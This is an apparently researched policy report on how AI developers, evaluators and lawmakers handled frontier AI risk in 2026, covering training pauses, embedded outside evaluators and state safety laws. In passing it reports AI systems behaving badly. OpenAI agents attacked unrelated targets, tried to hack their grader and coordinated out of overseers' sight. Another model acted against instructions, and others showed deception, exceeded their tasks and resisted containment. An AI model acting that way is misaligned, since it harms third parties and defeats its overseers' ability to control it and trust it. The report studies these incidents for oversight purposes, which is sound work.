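He gave two reasons for acting in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had reported that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Tom's Hardware noted that nobody had independently audited such figures, and more code does not necessarily mean better models. METR later produced better evidence by reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a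 year earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). METR's researchers thought AI was responsible for much of the increase.

His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei compared them to a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not explain how he reached those figures. There is firmer evidence that OpenAI supervised its models poorly. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the models had shared what amounted to a message board for months during training, and that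 the company noticed only after the attack.

Anthropic had incidents too. Fortune (2026) reported that its Mythos 5 model took real-world actions against instructions while still believing it was in a simulation. By early September both companies had announced training pauses, and some people in the industry credited an open letter from AI company employees. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely thought to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses but hoped that next time the companies would act before losing control of anything.

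More pressure came from Anthropic's own staff. In the week of Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Amodei may have reached his conclusion independently, but by September he also needed to keep employees from leaving.

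### Three steps

Amodei's plan had three parts, and Anthropic could carry out only one of them alone:

- Each frontier developer would give embedded evaluators, outside assessors working inside the company, access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this coordination was legally difficult and needed government support.
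- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify that the other was complying.

He argued that developers would not lose their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown. That makes the plan easier for companies to accept, and it would also suit whichever company was ahead.

The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier. The replies suggest that Amodei was right that his rivals were willing to talk. But a company gives up nothing by endorsing a slowdown that depends on everyone else until the others agree to terms.

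### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei published an outline of a federal law for frontier developers, with five principles:

1. A company must assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.
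3. Every frontier developer must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company must wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. Once models reach certain levels of capability, the company may not train or deploy them without matching improvements in safety and security.

The last principle resembles the promise that Anthropic removed in February, except that it would bind every frontier developer. The outline also covers models that companies use only internally.

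Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei was also open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. He preferred blocking unsafe training because it would give companies a reason to make their technology safer. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, prefers the limit on computing power. Anthropic's own history supports the nonprofit's choice. The company struggled to show whether its models had become dangerous, and a regulator can measure computing power more easily than safety.

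The project's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), supported the first three principles. Lifland also wanted the government to be able to block models. He expected "many huge problems" with that power but thought it better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work for the public.

Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about time. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. Lifland thinks this would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed.

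### What Anthropic did alone

The November essay also listed steps Anthropic had taken that no law required. The company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

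Separately, Anthropic had stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it improved the filters that detect misuse. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

As a third step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it immediately, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei called the wait an experiment. He wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long. The two positions can be consistent, because the law would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

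Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. This may be a bigger sacrifice for the company than the delay, since experienced researchers are scarce and the dozens already moved will stay in their new jobs indefinitely.

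Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying training. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, someone would blow the whistle. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish the answer.

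### Six weeks that delay danger by two or three days

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about one-twentieth of the six weeks. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low.

The difference arises because the project modelled a delay to one pretraining run while other research and development continued. In those six weeks, researchers can still test ideas on existing models, and the run that starts in January can presumably use what they learn. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the project wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, so it has a stake in the debate. But its assumption that other research would continue matches what Anthropic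 announced.

Lifland expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, because it would apply to each new model and slow the use of AI to build better AI. He assumed that companies would keep to it for as long as AI was speeding up its own development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The table shows both sets of results.

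| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. He generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

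The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was much harsher about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but now thought 85 was closer. He assumed six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, so six 14-day waits would total 84 days. The real delay would probably be shorter, because Anthropic could keep doing research with the previous model. Gould and Bostock say their own estimates are so low for the same reason.

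All of these delays fall short of the year or two Amodei wanted. Even the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months. But these estimates measure only how much later dangerous AI would arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop thieves from copying its next model, that model could be safer without arriving much later.

### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI showed a different kind of restraint in September when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already built. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

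This is good evidence that a failed safety test can stop a launch, even when no rule requires the company to act on the result. It is less clear that OpenAI put safety ahead of profit. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI already faced investigations over the Hugging Face attack. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it did not go long without a new model.

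Shelving a model also leaves open what the company does with it internally. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 2026). These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

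Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would reduce both sales and misuse by outsiders. But it would not stop the models from escaping or speeding up research, and it would leave the most capable AI with the few companies that built it. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

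### The White House accord

The Trump administration did not adopt Amodei's proposed slowdown. On 29 September 2026 the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. All the companies except SpaceX had signed the Biden administration's voluntary commitments three years earlier, and xAI had signed the Seoul commitments.

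The new promises fit on one page, according to *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the promises cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Amodei wrote that the accord also encouraged steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

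On 3 December the White House announced that the companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These deadlines are easier to check than most of the 2023 promises. But a company could hire its auditor a month before the standards exist, and Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety teams and outside evaluators.

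The accord is voluntary, so missing a deadline carries no legal penalty of its own. Trump called it "morally binding" (webindia123, 2026, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*). His vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

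Companies may still fear the consequences of breaking the accord, because this administration had already told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and had forced two of the company's models offline. But a company that depends on the president's goodwill has a reason to avoid annoying him, which is different from a reason to make its models safer. The accord does not specify penalties for breaking a promise, so companies cannot know whether the government would treat them equally.

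### How much the restraint cost

Investors did not treat Anthropic's delay as a serious loss. The company's shares, listed on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement. The delay may not have caused the rise, because rumours about an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread over the same weekend. Still, shareholders who thought the company was giving away its lead would have had good reason to sell.

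Other circumstances had reduced the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic that autumn. The same commenter thought Chinese companies were falling behind because American developers had made it harder to train new models on the answers of existing ones. If so, Anthropic's six-week delay came when its rivals were least able to take advantage of it.

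The hold on releases is the best evidence of a real sacrifice, because Anthropic cannot sell a model it has not released. But releasing a model with weak filters could also have been expensive, since officials might have forced it offline, as they did with Fable 5 in June.

Anthropic restrained itself least in AI-driven research, although this was one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. The training delay and the hold on releases both let that research continue. Only the 14-day wait limits it directly, and of all the steps, competitors would gain the most from this one if they didn't do the same.

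Giansiracusa was therefore wrong that companies would not slow down at all, and Amodei deserves credit for acting before he had an agreement. But the evidence fits the narrower claim that self-restraint works when companies give up little by it. Both companies chose how long to hold back, and neither is known to have let a rival take a lasting lead.

It would be a better test if Anthropic extended a delay while a rival released a stronger model. That could happen as early as January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its safety work is good enough to begin training.

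## Outside evaluators inside the companies, autumn 2026

Six people from METR began working inside Anthropic in October, under the plan for embedded evaluators that Amodei published in September. When Anthropic decides in January whether to start training, they may be able to tell the public whether it decided well. In November, OpenAI made narrower agreements with four outside groups, including METR.

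Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, notes that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. A final test also reveals little about how a company monitors its models or reacts when one misbehaves, and a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than usual.

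### What the evaluators can see, publish and stop

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or was commercially sensitive. METR's staff can see such material and publish their conclusions.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the announcement, gives the main terms. METR's team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto a METR report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how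 its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also uses other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

Altman had promised similar access on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* instead announced a set of pilots, each with its own subject:

- Apollo planned to send six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists its questions, which include whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether they have tried to do so when OpenAI's staff use them.
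- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

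The table compares the two companies' terms.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, records and staff, which differ for each group |
| Scope | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | A specific subject for each group |
| Funding | METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models | The same for METR. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
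| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, which can include the evidence behind a conclusion |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can ask for delays, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Duration | Ongoing, but no law obliges Anthropic to continue | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |

None of these evaluators can stop a release or a training run, but OpenAI's terms let one of them, Transluce, report to a body that can. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's findings without redactions, and Transluce can bring the committee disputes about access. But the public will learn nothing from Transluce about models that OpenAI uses only internally, including those that many employees thought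 too dangerous to release.

OpenAI also has more control over Transluce's work than its announcement suggests. It must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce can publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce said its access was not comparable to "employee-level" access, and it hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027.

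The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI's choice of partners in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but concluded that the pilots did not meet Altman's pledge. He found it plausible that they met OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, which asks companies to hire outside auditors. He thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

By early December Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo's questions also cover testing and internal use, so it may be unable to answer some of them. It could complain publicly because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions of its work. That right helps readers judge when to discount a reassuring report, but it does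 not give Apollo more access.

### Bank examiners have the state behind them

Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners regulators station at the largest banks, as Amodei did in September. Karpf objected that such monitoring does not work without a government requirement and "the looming threat of draconian fines".

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones throughout the year. They can inspect any of a bank's records and question its officers under oath. They rate the bank and tell its managers what to fix. If the managers don't fix it, the agency can fine the bank, restrict its business or ban executives from the industry. A bank cannot make its examiners leave, and obstructing an examination is a federal crime.

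METR has none of these powers, but it can publish what it finds, which bank examiners generally can't. Regulators keep most examination reports confidential, partly because a bad one could start a run on the bank. Publicity is METR's only leverage, so a redaction weakens METR much more than it would an examiner, who relies on penalties and hardly needs publicity.

State power does not guarantee good supervision either. Federal examiners worked inside Wells Fargo while its employees were opening millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2017 the Comptroller's office reviewed its own work and found that examiners had known since 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about the bank's sales practices, but it found no evidence that they had investigated the causes at the time. Karpf is probably right that access without penalties is weak, but the Wells Fargo examiners had access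 and the power to penalize, and still missed the problem for years.

The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best precedent for Anthropic's side, but insurers and a federal regulator back it. A bad METR report could embarrass Anthropic, alarm its shareholders or give an attorney general a reason to investigate, but each of these depends on someone other than METR choosing to act.

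### Pay and the comparison with Enron

Karpf's next objection was about who would pay the evaluators and how much. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at about $400,000, and its competitors were offering top engineers tens or hundreds of millions. If the evaluators earned similar salaries, he argued, the money would come from funders deeply invested in Anthropic, but if they earned a fifth as much as the employees doing the same work at the next desk, they would eventually apply for a job at the company. The evaluators would then either become a "revolving door to the industry" or be "utterly outmatched".

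He thought the arrangement looked more like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron than like modern banking. Enron, a Houston energy company, hid debts in partnerships it had set up and reported profits it had not made. Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, approved its accounts. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's building, and Enron hired many of them, including its chief accounting officer. When an Andersen specialist objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off Enron's work.

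Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Staff at its auditor, Andersen, had shredded large numbers of documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm had collapsed.

METR resembles Andersen in some respects. Its staff have desks at the company they assess, could earn more by joining it, and can stay only while it lets them. But METR has no consulting contract to lose, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic for its income as Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron. Karpf's one-fifth figure is an illustration, not what METR pays.

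Enron also fits Karpf's argument about the state less well than he suggests. American law already required listed companies to have independent auditors, and a federal agency could punish those who approved false accounts. Andersen still failed, because Enron chose it, paid it and hired its staff. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from most consulting for the companies they audit, creating a board to inspect auditors, and making senior audit staff wait a year before taking top financial jobs at a client.

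AI companies have started to adopt similar rules without a law. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company. OpenAI has protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods, which should slow the revolving door if they are long enough. But each company wrote its own rules, and nobody outside has a duty to enforce them.

### How independent METR is

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the blogger SE Gyges answered "No." Karpf relied on this essay for his criticism of METR. Gyges's most serious complaint was about friendships. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it worked in the same research centre as some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. Gyges thought that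 standard would probably rule METR out of assessing Anthropic at all.

Gyges also doubted that METR was big enough to keep a record of what Anthropic was doing, let alone check it. METR had told reporters that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. The FAA's Boeing office had the same difficulty.

The financial complaints are more complicated. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models, and Gyges pointed out that these are worth millions of dollars. Another complaint concerns Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation from which METR later split. METR has since received $10 million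 from a RAND programme that Coefficient funded. Gyges suspected that everyone involved had expected the money to reach METR, but admitted having no proof.

METR answers that independent funding helps keep its research accurate. It says it has never accepted money from AI companies and cannot take donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. These policies address the most direct ways of buying influence but not Gyges's point about Coefficient, because the donation ban covers a frontier developer's employees and not its investors.

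METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which will pay for more staff. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. But the people with the most relevant expertise have often worked at the companies or know people who do, so a rule strict enough to satisfy Gyges might exclude many of those best able to find a problem.

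Gyges went much further than this evidence supports, calling the comparison with banking regulators a "malicious lie" meant to sabotage real oversight. That is hard to believe, because Amodei's November proposal asked for a law forcing every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators. METR's staff know Anthropic can throw them out, which is a stronger objection. Gyges wanted Anthropic to sign a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers of oversight, beyond the right to publish. Anthropic could do that without waiting for Congress.

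### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR's reports are a partial test of whether these ties have made it timid. In May, before the embedding began, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but said Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude for the results to mean much, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

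METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed only because other evidence, including METR's own tests, had appeared since the model's release. METR published its original review alongside one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what the company had first claimed, and Arthur Andersen never did anything like this as Enron's auditor.

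The assessment that METR published on 5 November was a harder test because it drew on much more inside information. Among other things, METR criticized the public statement in Anthropic's August risk report that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

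The difference between 1.97 and two is tiny, but it matters because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for highly capable models at a doubling of the pace. Describing the figure as "not yet" two therefore sounded more reassuring than the evidence justified. Only an outsider with access to the private report could have noticed this.

Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from the same assessment, a much broader right than it had announced three weeks earlier, when it listed only narrow categories. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Either the October terms were meant to cover this assessment and allowed more redaction than Anthropic had suggested, or they were not and METR has yet to test them on a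 major report.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is good if the evidence would help competitors move faster, since a safety report that speeds up the race defeats its own purpose. But readers can't check whether it would, either. METR helped by listing the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so other experts would want to examine it themselves. For now they have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

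### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them what to look for. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

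The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to inform an outside evaluator handles sensitive information all the time and could break a rule about it in good faith. A company with valuable secrets needs some limit on what its staff give to outsiders. OpenAI's agreement with METR five weeks later suggests that the company did not object to METR itself. But colleagues who saw the dismissals may not have known what they were allowed to share. People who are unsure what could get them fired tend to say less, even if the company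 never meant to silence them.

Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's terms bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may refuse to confirm something, but Apollo can then disclose the refusal. The rule protects the company from gossip and honest mistakes, but an employee who takes a risk by speaking up may not get the information published. If only a few people could have known it, OpenAI might also work out from the request for confirmation who had talked.

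Federal law protects bank employees from retaliation if they report possible violations to a regulator. AI company employees who talk to METR or Apollo may not have the same protection, because both are private organisations. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to METR, which helps, but it can withdraw that encouragement.

Evaluators can rely less on conversations by reading records. METR will see logs of OpenAI's training run, and Transluce can read the raw reasoning that models produce as they work. But when a company generates far more data than six people can read, an employee usually has to tell the evaluators where to look.

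## Laws built on company safety policies, 2024 to 2026

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has forbidden developers from punishing safety staff who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that employers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns. The law also lets the state enforce safety policies that companies had previously followed by choice.

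### The bill Newsom vetoed

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was stricter. The final 2024 version covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, so a court could have found a company's plan inadequate even if the company had followed it.

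Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it selected models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security about smaller models.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic at first offered support only if legislators amended the bill, asking them to drop a planned new regulator and limit the attorney general's power to penalise companies before any harm occurred. Legislators accepted much of this, and Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

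Amodei gave his own account in a post on X in December 2026, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) published in full in Chinese. He wrote that Newsom was almost certain to veto the bill unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and that all the large companies hated it. He did not count Anthropic as large at the time. For several weeks he spent hours a day on a compromise, drafting alternative versions of the bill, writing most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and trying to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. Those companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict.

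In the same post, Amodei accused AI safety advocates of misreading the politics. He thinks they helped create the anti-regulation coalition of 2025 and 2026 by pushing too strong a bill and making it a partisan issue on social media. The veto fits his forecast, but Newsom vetoed the weakened bill, so Amodei's compromise did not produce a law either.

### How company policies became legal duties

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53 followed in September 2025. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* points out that the law dropped the shutdown requirement and outside audits included in earlier proposals.

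Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising the model's abilities and the results of its risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

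New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. She wrote that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version copies California's definitions. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, which leaves $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But an office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules without waiting for the legislature.

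The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most powerful general-purpose models. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Meta refused to sign it, so the company must show compliance another way.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that used over 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | The same as SB 53 | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
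| What they must publish | A redacted safety plan and audit report | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework | Summaries where these help reduce risk (the EU's AI Office gets the full documents) |
| Does the company choose its own thresholds? | Partly, but it must also take reasonable care | Yes | Yes, subject to any rules the state adds | Yes, but the AI Office can find them inadequate |
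| Who enforces it | California's attorney general | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general and Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

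Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315, which Amodei calls the strongest in the country.

### What the laws could do about a weakened policy

Suppose a developer has promised to pause if a model becomes able to do certain dangerous work, and tests show that its next model is close to that point. The company then deletes the promise, publishes its reasons and releases the model without the safeguards it once thought necessary.

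California could do little under SB 53, because the company changed its framework before releasing the model. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer faces a penalty if it "fails to comply with its own AI framework", and this company has complied with its new one. The law requires the company to publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general would have a case if the company had released the model first or had lied about the risk.

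New York's law has the same gap, unless its new office writes a rule to close it. The EU is in a stronger position because the AI Act itself imposes the duty to reduce systemic risk, and a company cannot edit the Act. If a company dropped some of its safeguards, the AI Office could decide that the remaining ones were inadequate. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have worked similarly, although California could have imposed penalties only after harm or an imminent threat.

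The penalties also differ greatly. The EU's maximum fine would be $1.95 billion for a company with annual revenue of $65 billion, the rate Anthropic had reached by August 2026. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

California had even less power over Anthropic's own change, because the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February was in its RSP, not in the Frontier Compliance Framework it had written for SB 53. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published by the Midas Project, Brittney Gallagher criticises the framework for defining levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with the framework, because it was "designed to be easy to pass".

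A company can also keep its policy and dispute what it means. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its own framework. Gallagher argues that reaching that level should have triggered safeguards against a model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It admitted it had no robust way to test for that ability. SB 53 was already in force, but no independent body was responsible for settling the disagreement before release.

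### Little enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no developer is known to have paid a fine under any of these laws. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. California will publish its first summary of reported incidents in 2027. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws.

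California has no systematic way to find out whether a lack of fines means that companies are complying. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough".

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend SB 53 as a first step. They argue that acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed, and that the law eases this problem by producing evidence about the risks. They also want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. So far the state has relied on companies' reports much more than it has checked them.

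### What the companies lobbied for

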